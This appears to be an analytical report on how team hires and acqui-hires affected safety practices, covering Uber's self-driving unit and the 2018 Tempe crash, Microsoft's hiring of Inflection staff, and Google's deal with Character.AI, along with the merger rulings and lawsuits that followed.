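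The NTSB was most concerned about what it called layers of safety redundancy, precautions that still work when another one fails, and ATG had removed several of them. ATG switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, whenever ATG's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the rest. After the crash, ATG changed its radar frequency, worked out the braking priorities with Volvo and had both systems running together within nine months. ATG could therefore have resolved the conflict before testing on public roads.

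Until the fall of 2017, each test car carried a second operator, who sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. ATG then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver. ATG told investigators this was an operational decision that let it run more test cars. Some employees had objected on safety grounds, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune. The change doubled the miles a pair of operators could log, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*.

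In November, within weeks of that change, several ATG engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. Business Insider, which saw the email, reported that they gave safety as the reason, because the car could not yet judge emergencies reliably and a sudden maneuver might endanger other drivers. ATG later restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking. There was an arguable case for each decision, but together they halved the number of people watching the road and made the car more dependent on the one who remained. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* argues that all prototypes make dangerous mistakes, so a company's rules for its safety drivers matter more than any single software fault.

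ATG also failed to use safety knowledge it already had. Its operator training course included motorized dummies simulating jaywalking pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers. Yet the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of jaywalking. One engineer told Business Insider that at ATG "one group doesn't know what the other is doing."

### Robbie Miller's email and other warnings

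Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager about to leave for another job, sent an 890-word email to Meyhofer, the software chief Jon Thomason and five other executives and lawyers. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, writes that Miller worked in testing operations, while Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, calls him the head of self-driving truck operations.

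Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's behavior or the technology. A car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. He wrote that ATG rarely fired operators for repeated bad driving, that several seemed poorly vetted or trained, and that the unit needed to work on "establishing a culture rooted in safety". He also described a car that had driven along a sidewalk for several meters. According to Gizmodo, he said that ATG had essentially ignored the incident until he raised it. Miller, who had worked on Google's self-driving project, wrote that Waymo might have grounded its whole fleet for weeks over the same behavior.

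The news site The Information, which published the email, said that 15 former and five current employees corroborated Miller's claims. The executives reportedly did not reply, although Miller's superior told him that the team would look into it. Five days was little time to act on a broad complaint about the operation, but several of Miller's points, including the vetting and discipline of operators, concerned practices that were months old. ATG could have noticed them without his email.

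Official records show fewer accidents than Miller's account suggests. ATG's files list 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, or about two a month. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's. In one, Uber's car hit a bent post in a bicycle lane, and in another it hit a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. In the remaining two, pedestrians vandalized stationary cars. Miller's figure implies roughly a dozen damaged cars in February alone. Both could be right if he also counted damage that happened while people were driving, or scrapes too small for the official list.

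The NTSB's figures also do not show that Uber's cars were blameless when others hit them. In 25 of those 33 crashes, the Uber car was hit from behind, which is more likely if a car brakes for no good reason. In Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture*, Ryan Kelley, a safety driver in Pittsburgh, said that in December 2017 his car kept braking hard for people on the sidewalk, until he was too ill to drive. He claimed that a manager accused the drivers of faking their symptoms, which Uber denies. Kelley also said that the manager suspended testing on that route after riding in the car and experiencing the problem himself. Uber fired Kelley the next month. Kelley blamed his safety complaints, while Uber said he had failed to report that his car rolled through a stop sign.

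### What ATG changed

ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it used only a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters and drove no faster than 25 mph. It put two operators in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. ATG also removed the one-second suppression and let the car brake hard to reduce the force of a crash it could not avoid.

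The organizational changes addressed problems that new software could not fix. ATG set up a safety department, hired an experienced safety manager to run it, and recruited an aviation safety specialist to lead operational safety. The training and operational safety teams moved out of the operations department and became independent of the people developing and testing the cars. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop. The NTSB thought these changes might bring the most lasting benefit, but said only that the plan "begins to address" the deficiencies. ATG expected to need four to five years to put a full safety management system in place, but after two years Uber agreed to hand the unit to Aurora.

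It is harder to tell whether attitudes changed. Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive since 2017, told staff in November 2018 that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. The next month Meyhofer spoke of building "a culture rooted in safety", the phrase Miller had used in his email. Ten current and former employees told Business Insider that most of the same leaders remained and that people feared retaliation for speaking up. But in a leaked staff survey from October, 83% said that ATG valued safety in developing the technology, and 82% felt able to report safety concerns without retaliation. The survey covered far more people than the interviews, but anyone who feared retaliation might not have trusted an employer's questionnaire.

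### Whether the hiring explains the safety failures

None of the NTSB's findings concerns how Uber recruited its engineers, so any link between the hiring and the crash is an inference. The forty people from NREC amounted to less than 4% of ATG by 2018, and some of the Carnegie Mellon recruits had already left to start rival companies. Rapid growth could therefore have outweighed whatever habits the first group brought. ATG hired hundreds of operators without building the supervision they needed.

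But the Pittsburgh group had a lot of influence for its size. Meyhofer ran the unit, and NREC's former staff formed the core of its Pittsburgh team, according to Business Insider. Engineers in San Francisco complained that these people were academics who had never built a real product and kept their jobs through their ties to Meyhofer. The Pittsburgh team considered the San Francisco engineers whiny and ungrateful. The complaint about products was unfair, since NREC had a record of working for clients. The feud may help explain why teams knew so little about each other's work.

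The Otto purchase explains the trouble of 2016 and early 2017 well, including the rushed San Francisco launch. It explains the crash less well, because ATG removed the second operator and suppressed emergency braking several months after Levandowski left. The purchase could still have contributed if the engineers who left after it were the ones most willing to object, but the reports on the 19 departures do not establish that.

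Pressure from management fits the timing better. Business Insider's sources said that ATG's leaders feared Khosrowshahi would close the unit and planned to impress him with a demonstration ride around April 2018. In November 2017, a product manager set a target of at most one "bad experience" per ride for a public demonstration. Two days later, the engineers sent their email about emergency maneuvers. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother, but the engineers gave only safety reasons in the email. The NTSB also recorded ATG's concern about false alarms.

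Some staff also received bonuses for meeting milestones, though Uber said these applied to only a few people. In its safety report, Uber conceded that some of its earlier measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". If managers judge a car by how far it drives without human help, operators have a reason not to take the wheel. Miller, by then chief safety officer at a company making driver-assistance systems for trucks, argued in The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) that the focus on miles made the public less safe.

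The Carnegie Mellon engineers may also have brought safety habits that did not suit the new job. NREC built machines to strip paint from warships, count trees in orchards and inspect gas pipelines, and few of these operated among pedestrians. An informal approach might have been adequate for a laboratory of 150 people with a handful of prototypes. NREC later had one person in charge of operations, safety and testing, an arrangement similar to ATG's, although he had years of testing experience. There is too little evidence about NREC's procedures in 2015 to say whether Uber's recruits left a strong safety culture behind or never had one suited to city streets.

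Google is a partial comparison because it also built its team from veterans of DARPA's driverless races. Miller believed Google would have responded much more strictly to a car on a sidewalk. If he was right, companies that hired from the same small field ended up with different safety cultures, which suggests the difference came from what each did after hiring. But this rests on one person's judgment, and Google had started nearly six years before Uber.

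The evidence shows that a company can hire technical experts without acquiring the institutions needed to use their expertise safely, but it does not show that hiring the Carnegie Mellon team caused the crash. Some of ATG's people seem to have brought high standards with them, including the engineers who doubted the testing and Miller, who had seen how Google worked. But ATG had no safety department responsible for acting on their concerns. It created one only after Herzberg's death, and had to hire again to find people to run it.

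## Microsoft and Inflection, 2024: safety promises and merger rulings after a team leaves

In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost everyone at Inflection AI, a startup that had signed the same public safety promises as Microsoft eight months earlier. Inflection continued under new managers and signed another set of promises in May. Nobody has investigated Inflection's safety practices as the NTSB investigated Uber's, but the promises were public, so outsiders can check some of what happened to them. Because of the deal, three European authorities also had to decide whether hiring a team can count as a merger.

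### What Microsoft paid for

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022. The company trained its own large language models and in May 2023 released Pi, a free chatbot meant to be a friendly companion and adviser. Microsoft had already invested in Inflection and given it a line of credit. On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that Suleyman would run a new organization, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as chief scientist.

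The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later examined the contracts and described their terms in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft bought a nonexclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property and paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claims over the hiring. It enlarged the line of credit and loosened its conditions. It also agreed that some of its new employees would give Inflection technical support for a transition period.

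The CMA left the sums out of its published decision. Press reports at the time put the total at about $650 million, with about $620 million for the license and $30 million for the waiver. By those figures, nearly all the money was formally a payment for technology. But the CMA thought such technology soon loses its value unless a team with the right expertise keeps developing it. Microsoft told the CMA it had no use for the rest of Inflection, because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot, and did not want a second one or Pi's users.

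Sean White became Inflection's chief executive on the day Microsoft announced the deal. The company turned to selling AI models to businesses, which it had barely begun to do before. It kept Pi running, but in August it announced a limit on free users' messages to save computing power. It also said it would let users export their conversations.

The CMA observed that Inflection needed its former employees to help the new ones during the transition, even though it still owned all its code and models. This is the best evidence that tacit knowledge left with the team. The published decision does not reveal how long the help lasted or whether it covered safety work.

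### The promises Inflection made

In July 2023, Inflection, Microsoft and five other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting their models from theft and reporting publicly on the models' abilities and limits. *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) reports that Suleyman represented Inflection at the White House and that Microsoft sent its president, Brad Smith. In *The precautionary principle* (2023), a statement published that day, Inflection wrote that powerful AI systems had to remain "under meaningful human control".

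Inflection followed this with a frontier safety policy on October 30. The summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies, describes a plan to scale up models in phases, with safety tests before release and monitoring afterwards (AGORA, *Our Policy on Frontier Safety (Inflection)*, 2023). Three days later, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, Inflection and Microsoft were among the companies that joined governments in a statement on safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

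The old team was still at Inflection for all of this. It had been gone for two months when Inflection signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on May 21, 2024, a day after announcing its new management team. Microsoft and 14 other companies also signed.

The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, unless they had already done so. Each framework would explain how the company measured severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below that point, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes Hoffman as looking forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France.

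Inflection had still not published a safety framework by December 2025, though Microsoft had, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Of the 20 companies that had promised to publish one, 12 had done so. IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR did not count as full frameworks for severe risks, and the other six, including Inflection, had nothing listed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight signatories that broke the promise.

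METR did not treat Inflection's October 2023 policy as a framework, though Inflection might have argued that it already was one. The policy predates the Seoul commitments' specific requirements. Almost all of the team behind it had since left, so even if it counted as a framework, it would be unclear whether the new company followed it.

There is only weak evidence that the hiring caused Inflection's failure to publish a safety framework. Inflection's new managers signed the Seoul commitments knowing who had left. Mistral AI, a French developer that had not lost its team in this way, did not publish a framework either. Inflection's move from consumer chatbots to business software may also have made a plan for extreme risks seem less urgent. That move was part of the deal with Microsoft, so the hiring could have contributed indirectly.

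Publishing a safety framework is a modest test in any case. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, partly drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low, and their commitments were often too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

### Inflection's record on the White House commitments

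In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Microsoft met 22 and Inflection met 11. Every other company that signed in July 2023 met at least 20.

Inflection did less than even its 11 points suggest. It received four points for labeling AI-generated sound and images because its main models produced neither. Five more points rest wholly or partly on documents from 2023, when the old team was still there. Another is for membership of a US government consortium on AI safety, which Inflection may have joined before the team left. Only one point clearly reflects work by the new company, which showed examples of what a later version of Pi could do.

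Inflection did better than Microsoft on only one indicator, whether a company gives its trust and safety team real power. Google was the only other company of the 16 to meet it. Inflection's safety team had the authority to block malicious users and put protections in place, but the evidence dates from 2023. Nobody has established whether the new company gave its staff the same authority, or whether the people who moved to Microsoft kept theirs. Microsoft's score doesn't settle this, because Wang and colleagues based much of it on Phi-4, a language model from Microsoft's researchers, and did not assess Suleyman's organization separately.

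The scores measure what companies disclose, and there is no earlier score for comparison, so they do not show that Inflection became less safe after March 2024. Some of the gaps are also older than the deal. In 2023 Inflection wrote that it had an internal safety team and hired outside experts to attack its models, but it gave too few details to earn any points for testing. Adobe, which lost no comparable team, also scored 11.

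A year after the White House commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven signatories what they had done to honor them. Wang and colleagues report that all but Inflection replied, which is one small sign of change. The new managers may not have known what their predecessors had done, or a small company in the middle of a reorganization may have ignored a journalist.

### Who has to keep a promise after the team leaves

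Companies made these commitments, so the one Suleyman made at the White House applied to Inflection and did not carry over when he changed jobs. Microsoft had made its own version of the same promises, which covered the work he and his colleagues did there. It had also published more about its safety practices than Inflection ever had.

The problem was at Inflection, which still had Pi, its users and the company's public promises, but had lost most of the people who knew how Pi worked. None of the terms in the CMA's published decision makes Microsoft responsible for Inflection's safety commitments, although the CMA removed some details of the contracts. Microsoft stressed that the agreements did not transfer Pi, its users or their data, in order to argue that it had not taken over a business. This also means that Inflection was still responsible for looking after those users.

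The White House commitments carried no penalties or monitoring, so nobody could have forced either company to keep them. The version Inflection signed also applied only to models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and every other model then available. In Inflection's own tests, its last model before the deal came close to the leading models but did not surpass them, so the commitments, read strictly, may never have covered Pi.

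A written record of how a company meets its commitments would help new managers take over. Wang and colleagues praise a page on which Anthropic, another signatory, matches each promise with what it has done. They recommend such reports so that the public can check them, but a new safety manager could also use one to learn which tests the company runs and why.

### When a team counts as a business

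Under UK merger law, the CMA can review a deal even if no one buys a company. The deal must cause two "enterprises" to cease to be distinct, and the Enterprise Act 2002 defines an enterprise as all or part of a business's activities. A buyer that acquires only "bare assets", such as equipment or workers it could have found separately on the open market, has not acquired an enterprise.

The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting people and buying assets one by one. If so, the CMA had to decide whether the extra value arose because these people had already worked together, using these assets, at Inflection.

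Microsoft said it had only hired people. Each recruit had resigned and accepted an individual offer that didn't depend on anyone else's acceptance, and some employees had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere. It said the license was meant to protect the recruits from lawsuits if they used what they knew. Inflection still owned its technology and could use Pi however it wanted, while the former employees were now working on Copilot.

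The CMA looked at the deal's effect rather than its legal form. Microsoft made its job offers only after Inflection agreed to waive its claims, and the core of the team then moved. The recruits brought established projects, priorities and ways of working, and continued developing consumer AI at Microsoft. In the CMA's view, Microsoft could not have bought that continuity on the open market. It concluded that, in this case, the team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the license.

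The ruling could therefore cover a talent raid that involves no license, provided that the team continues its earlier work. It would be harder to apply to an employer that spreads its recruits across unrelated projects. Separating the recruits would also be more likely to break up any safety habits they shared, so the hires that best preserve a team's safety culture may be the most open to merger review.

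Besides finding an enterprise, the CMA had to show that the deal met a turnover or market-share test. Inflection's revenue was too small for the turnover test, so the CMA used the market-share test, which required the merged businesses to supply at least 25% of some product in the UK. In February 2024, Pi and Copilot each had less than 5% of UK web visits to a selection of 14 chatbots, so on these figures the two alone would have failed the test. But the CMA also counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because it considered that Microsoft's 2019 investment gave the company influence over OpenAI's policy. That brought the total to between 60% and 70%.

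### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA looked for harm to competition in two markets, consumer chatbots and the underlying AI models, and found little in either. Pi ranked tenth among the 14 chatbots, far behind the ninth, and its share of visits had not grown in early 2024 while many rivals were attracting more users. Microsoft regularly tracked other competitors in its internal documents but seldom mentioned Inflection.

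Inflection thought Pi's emotional intelligence set it apart. Most rivals could not judge this, partly because they hardly knew Pi and partly because nobody had an objective way to measure it. Several said that other chatbots could do the same. Two competitors named Inflection's engineers and leaders among its main strengths, but this talent had not made the company a strong competitor. The CMA cleared the deal on September 4, 2024, without a deeper investigation.

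This evidence is also relevant to Inflection's safety promises, because the company was already struggling to win users and might have cut its work on Pi, including safety testing, even if Microsoft had hired nobody. The CMA assessed the deal against the conditions before it and did not predict exactly what Inflection would have done without the deal.

The CMA mentioned safety only in passing, as one of several qualities people use to judge AI models. It could in principle have gone further, since UK merger guidelines protect the quality of products as well as their price. But it would have had to show that weaker competition was likely to make chatbots less safe. Inflection's loss of the people who understood Pi is a different kind of harm. In its review, the CMA treated what remained of Inflection as a third party and did not ask whether the company could still run Pi safely.

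### The European Commission and Germany

All three European authorities considered the deal a merger, but only the CMA had the power to rule on its effects.

| Authority | Was it a merger? | Could it review the deal? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Yes | Yes, counting ChatGPT's market share | Cleared in September 2024 |
| European Commission | Yes | No, after seven countries withdrew their requests | No decision |
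| Germany's Bundeskartellamt | Yes | No, because Pi had too few German users | Closed in November 2024 |

*Aqui-hire*, by the law firm Noerr, explains that the deal fell below the EU's turnover thresholds for automatic review by the Commission. Seven member states had asked the Commission to review it anyway under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets countries refer deals to Brussels. From 2021, the Commission had encouraged such requests even from countries that could not review a deal under their own laws. It had used this approach against the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of GRAIL, a maker of cancer tests.

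On September 3, 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries could not refer deals to the European Commission if they had no power to review those deals themselves. The court held that Article 22 was not meant to be a "corrective mechanism" for gaps in the Commission's powers, according to Willkie's *Top EU Court Annuls European Commission Block of Illumina/Grail Acquisition* (2024). Three days later, the Commission withdrew its decisions against Illumina (European Commission, *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188*, 2024).

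All seven countries then withdrew their requests about Inflection. The Commission announced this on September 18, a day before its deadline, in a statement reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024). It still considered the agreements a merger in substance, partly because what it called the "new Inflection" would focus on a different business. Microsoft replied that hiring talent promotes competition and should not count as a merger, according to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024).

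Germany's cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, took up the case next. It had not previously thought merger law covered direct hiring, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft/Inflection* (2025). This time it examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders, and found that hiring Inflection's workforce and gaining the use of its key intellectual property amounted to a takeover.

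German law has a threshold designed for young companies that are worth a lot but sell little. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's cartel office, can review a deal worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in Germany. Microsoft had paid enough, but Pi had too few German users, so the office closed the case. Its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) nevertheless warned that the office could review similar deals and block them if necessary.

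The office's president, Andreas Mundt, said the purpose was to preserve diversity in new digital markets, and the announcement did not mention safety. The rule is also poorly suited to safety concerns. A research laboratory may know a lot about dangerous AI systems but have no product or customers in Germany, and the office would then probably have no power over a deal to hire its staff.

### Changes since 2024

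The UK has since made deals like this one easier to review. The merger rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 took effect in January 2025. They allow the CMA to act even when the two businesses don't compete, if one supplies at least a third of some product in the UK and has UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a sufficient connection to the country. Microsoft might well meet this test through its office software alone, so the CMA would not need to count ChatGPT.

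In March 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not itself qualify for merger review (Ticker, 2025). The CMA had been asking whether Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had grown into a stronger form of control since 2019, so its decision did not contradict the assumption in the Inflection case that Microsoft already had some influence. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* discusses what the OpenAI decision means for partnerships in which control changes over time.

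Some EU countries have laws that let them examine deals below their usual thresholds, and they can still refer those deals to the Commission. Italy did this in October 2024 with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli startup whose software manages AI computing. The Commission accepted the case and cleared the purchase in December. Run:ai was an ordinary acquisition, but the Commission regards some team hires as mergers, so countries might be able to refer a license-and-hire deal in the same way.

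## Google and Character.AI, 2024 to 2026: the company left behind

In August 2024, Google hired the two founders of Character.AI and about 30 of its researchers. The startup ran an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters such as Aristotle and Pikachu, and many of its users were teenagers. Character.AI kept the app and its users. Families whose children had come to harm then sued both companies, and Character.AI went bankrupt in 2026. Because of the court records, far more is known about Character.AI after the hires than about Inflection. The records also address who is liable for a product once the people who made it work elsewhere, a question that never came up in court in the Inflection case.

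### Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas change employers

As engineers at Google, Shazeer and De Freitas developed LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. They wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some of its employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words, because they are used to words having an author who means them. Google encouraged Shazeer and De Freitas to stay and keep working on the technology, but they left in November 2021 and founded Character.AI.

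The *Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida took this history from a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose son had used the app. A court must treat a plaintiff's allegations as true when it decides whether a case can go ahead, so some of these details remain unproven. If they are right, the founders had already heard from colleagues about the danger that Garcia later sued over, and had disagreed about what to do.

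The chatbots went online about a year later. By March 2023, investors valued the company at more than a billion dollars even though it had no revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). In May 2023 it launched a mobile app and began renting computing power from Google, which received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. Google was therefore a supplier and a potential shareholder well before it hired anyone back.

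Character.AI announced the license-and-hire deal on August 2, 2024. Google paid $2.7 billion, took a non-exclusive license to the startup's language model and gave up its convertible note. *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (Sisco, 2025) reports that investors were to sell their shares at a $2.5 billion valuation. If so, most of the money probably went to shareholders, including the founders, rather than to the company that had to keep the app running.

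Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. On June 17, 2026, after less than two years back at Google, he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). Google's license to Character.AI's model did not depend on his staying, but he took whatever he knew and hadn't written down to a competitor.

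### Harm and warnings before the deal

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14. According to her complaint, he became dependent on it within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family and quit his school basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing about the app. He spent much of his time in romantic and sexual conversations with chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide on February 28, 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of them.

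The complaint blamed the app's design as well as what the chatbots wrote. The company did not check users' ages, and users could not report problems or filter out indecent content. Many characters insisted they were real people, and some claimed to be licensed therapists. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and up.

Setzer died five months before the deal, while the founders still ran the company. Families in other states brought similar cases, and the later settlement covered the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The other teenager, 13-year-old Juliana Peralta of Colorado, died in November 2023, so the founders' departure cannot have caused either death.

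The Information's *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning on Safety* (2025) reports that people inside Character.AI also worried before the deal about how its products were affecting children. As at Uber's self-driving unit, their concern did not lead to prompt changes. Character.AI introduced its best-known protections for teenagers only after Garcia sued.

Problems continued after the founders left. After the lawsuit made Setzer's name public, Futurism reported that the platform was hosting chatbots that impersonated him. Users create most of Character.AI's characters, so the company had to find and remove such chatbots after they appeared. The remaining company was responsible for this failure, but the founders had built the service around user-created characters. There is no count of harmful chatbots or conversations from before and after August 2024, so it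 is unclear whether moderation got worse.

### What the remaining company could still do

Dominic Perella, Character.AI's general counsel, became interim chief executive. Most of the staff stayed, but the company gave up training its own frontier models. It later relied on open-weight models, which other developers publish for anyone to use, and trained them further.

Character.AI still had more than 20 million monthly users in 2025, most of them young, according to the *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group critical of the company. In September 2024, Perella told staff that growth had slowed partly because students were going back to school, The Information reported. This suggests that the business depended heavily on young users, who most needed protection.

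The company's announcements and the court records give this sequence of safety measures:

| Date | Measure | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| By August 2024 | The app's rating for ages 12 and up ends | No stated reason |
| October 2024 | Suicide-hotline messages, a reminder after an hour of use, and less suggestive content for minors | Garcia's lawsuit, the same week |
| December 2024 | A separate, more restrictive model for users under 18 | A lawsuit by two Texas families, days earlier |
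| March 2025 | Weekly activity emails for parents | The company's promise of parental controls in December |
| November 2025 | An end to open-ended chat for users under 18, with new age checks | More lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry in September |

Nearly every measure followed a lawsuit or official pressure, though the company may already have been preparing some of them. In October 2024 it said it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy during the previous six months, so this hiring could have started before the deal. But the company could have added a hotline message sooner, since one is simple to build and the app had been public for two years.

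The ban on open-ended chat for minors went much further than the earlier measures, though teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with their characters. When Character.AI announced the ban in October 2025, it cited news reports and questions from regulators about how such conversations affect teenagers even when content filters work. Google's employees had raised a similar concern about LaMDA in 2021.

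A company can check ages, limit hours and close a feature without a team able to train a frontier model. These measures mostly take money and a willingness to lose users. Training a model to respond well to a suicidal teenager is harder, and the researchers who left might have helped with that. But they had not solved the problem while they were there, and an open-weight model can also be trained to refuse or redirect a conversation. The loss of tacit knowledge therefore probably mattered less here than at NREC, where the people who left had been running the projects.

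### How the families' lawsuits reached Google

Garcia sued Character.AI, both founders and Google in October 2024. Google had not bought Character.AI, so it did not inherit the startup's liabilities. A Google spokesperson called the two companies "entirely separate" and said Google had not designed or managed any part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Garcia's lawyers therefore had to connect Google to the product itself.

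Garcia argued that Google had made a component of the app. Under Florida law, a company that supplies a part can be liable for harm caused by the finished product if the part is defective, or if the company plays a substantial role in building the part into the product and this makes the product defective. The court held that Google would have supplied nothing if Character.AI had only used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had already made public. But Garcia also alleged that the startup's model was "invented and initially built at Google", and that Google had provided specialized computing without which the app could not have existed. The court ruled that this was enough for the claim to go ahead.

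The lawyers also argued that Google had aided and abetted the startup's wrongdoing. To be liable for this, a defendant must have actually known about the wrongdoing and substantially helped it, so carelessness is not enough. The court accepted that Google's internal research into LaMDA's dangers could be evidence of knowledge, and that its cloud services could count as substantial help. In 2023 the Supreme Court had refused to hold Twitter liable for terrorists' use of a service open to everyone. The Florida court thought Google's position was different because Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its services to Character.AI's needs.

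On May 21, 2025, the court allowed almost the whole case to continue, dismissing only a claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress. It held that the app could count as a product under product-liability law where the complaint concerned design choices such as missing age checks. It was also "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. Four months later, Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that the company had tried to pass off sexual messages to her son as "product features" and protected speech.

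The August 2024 license-and-hire deal had little to do with the claims against Google. Google stayed in the case because of LaMDA and its cloud services, which predated the deal. The deal came up mainly when Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia replied that the company had been an extension of its founders. She alleged that they had created it to get around Google's safety rules and then returned to Google, leaving "a shell of a company". The court let her collect evidence on this and allowed the founders to raise their objection again later.

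The ruling therefore does not make a buyer liable for a startup's product just because it hired the team and licensed the technology. In such a deal the startup provides technology to the buyer, whereas a component supplier would provide it to the startup. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes Character.AI as developed in Google, spun out and then partly brought back. A buyer without that history would be much harder to sue.

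Hiring a startup's team could still expose the buyer to a claim of aiding and abetting. The people it hires may know that the startup's product is hurting users. If the buyer keeps providing the startup with customized computing, a family could argue that it now has the knowledge and gives the help that such a claim requires. The court did not consider this argument, and Google's lawyers would presumably reply that what an employee learned in an earlier job is not automatically the employer's knowledge. Even so, the risk gives buyers a reason to ask about safety before a deal, though it could also discourage them from asking.

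Three more complaints against Character.AI and Google followed in September 2025. One accused the app's makers of harming children and then walking away "a billion dollars richer", according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). In January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle multiple lawsuits. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). The settlement left open whether Google was responsible, but staying legally separate from the startup did not spare Google more than a year of litigation or the need to settle.

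### The Justice Department's inquiry

By May 2025 the US Justice Department had told Google that it was examining whether Google and Character.AI had structured their agreement to avoid formal merger review, according to Sisco's unnamed sources. Google said that it was happy to answer regulators' questions, and that it had no ownership stake in Character.AI, which remained a separate company.

The inquiry was at an early stage, and Sisco noted that it might not lead to any action. The department does not appear to have announced an outcome.

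Google told both the antitrust authorities and the families that it had not taken over Character.AI. Microsoft had made a similar argument about Inflection. If an authority had treated the Google deal as a merger, that would not have decided the families' claims, because competition law and product-liability law use different tests. But it would have made the description "entirely separate" harder to defend.

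### Bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would close the platform if it could not find a buyer willing to keep it running. The company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Colin Adams, who was by then the company's chief executive, described its finances in a declaration to the court. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays the main figures from the news site 404 Media. The 2026 costs below are averages calculated from eight-month totals.

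| | Millions of dollars per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Highest revenue in any month | 5.3 |
| Loss as of August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

Character.AI spent about $9.5 million a month on computing and staff in 2026. Even at its highest monthly revenue, it would have lost more than $4 million a month before legal costs. This supports the company's own account, summarized in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but the business was unsustainable even without them.

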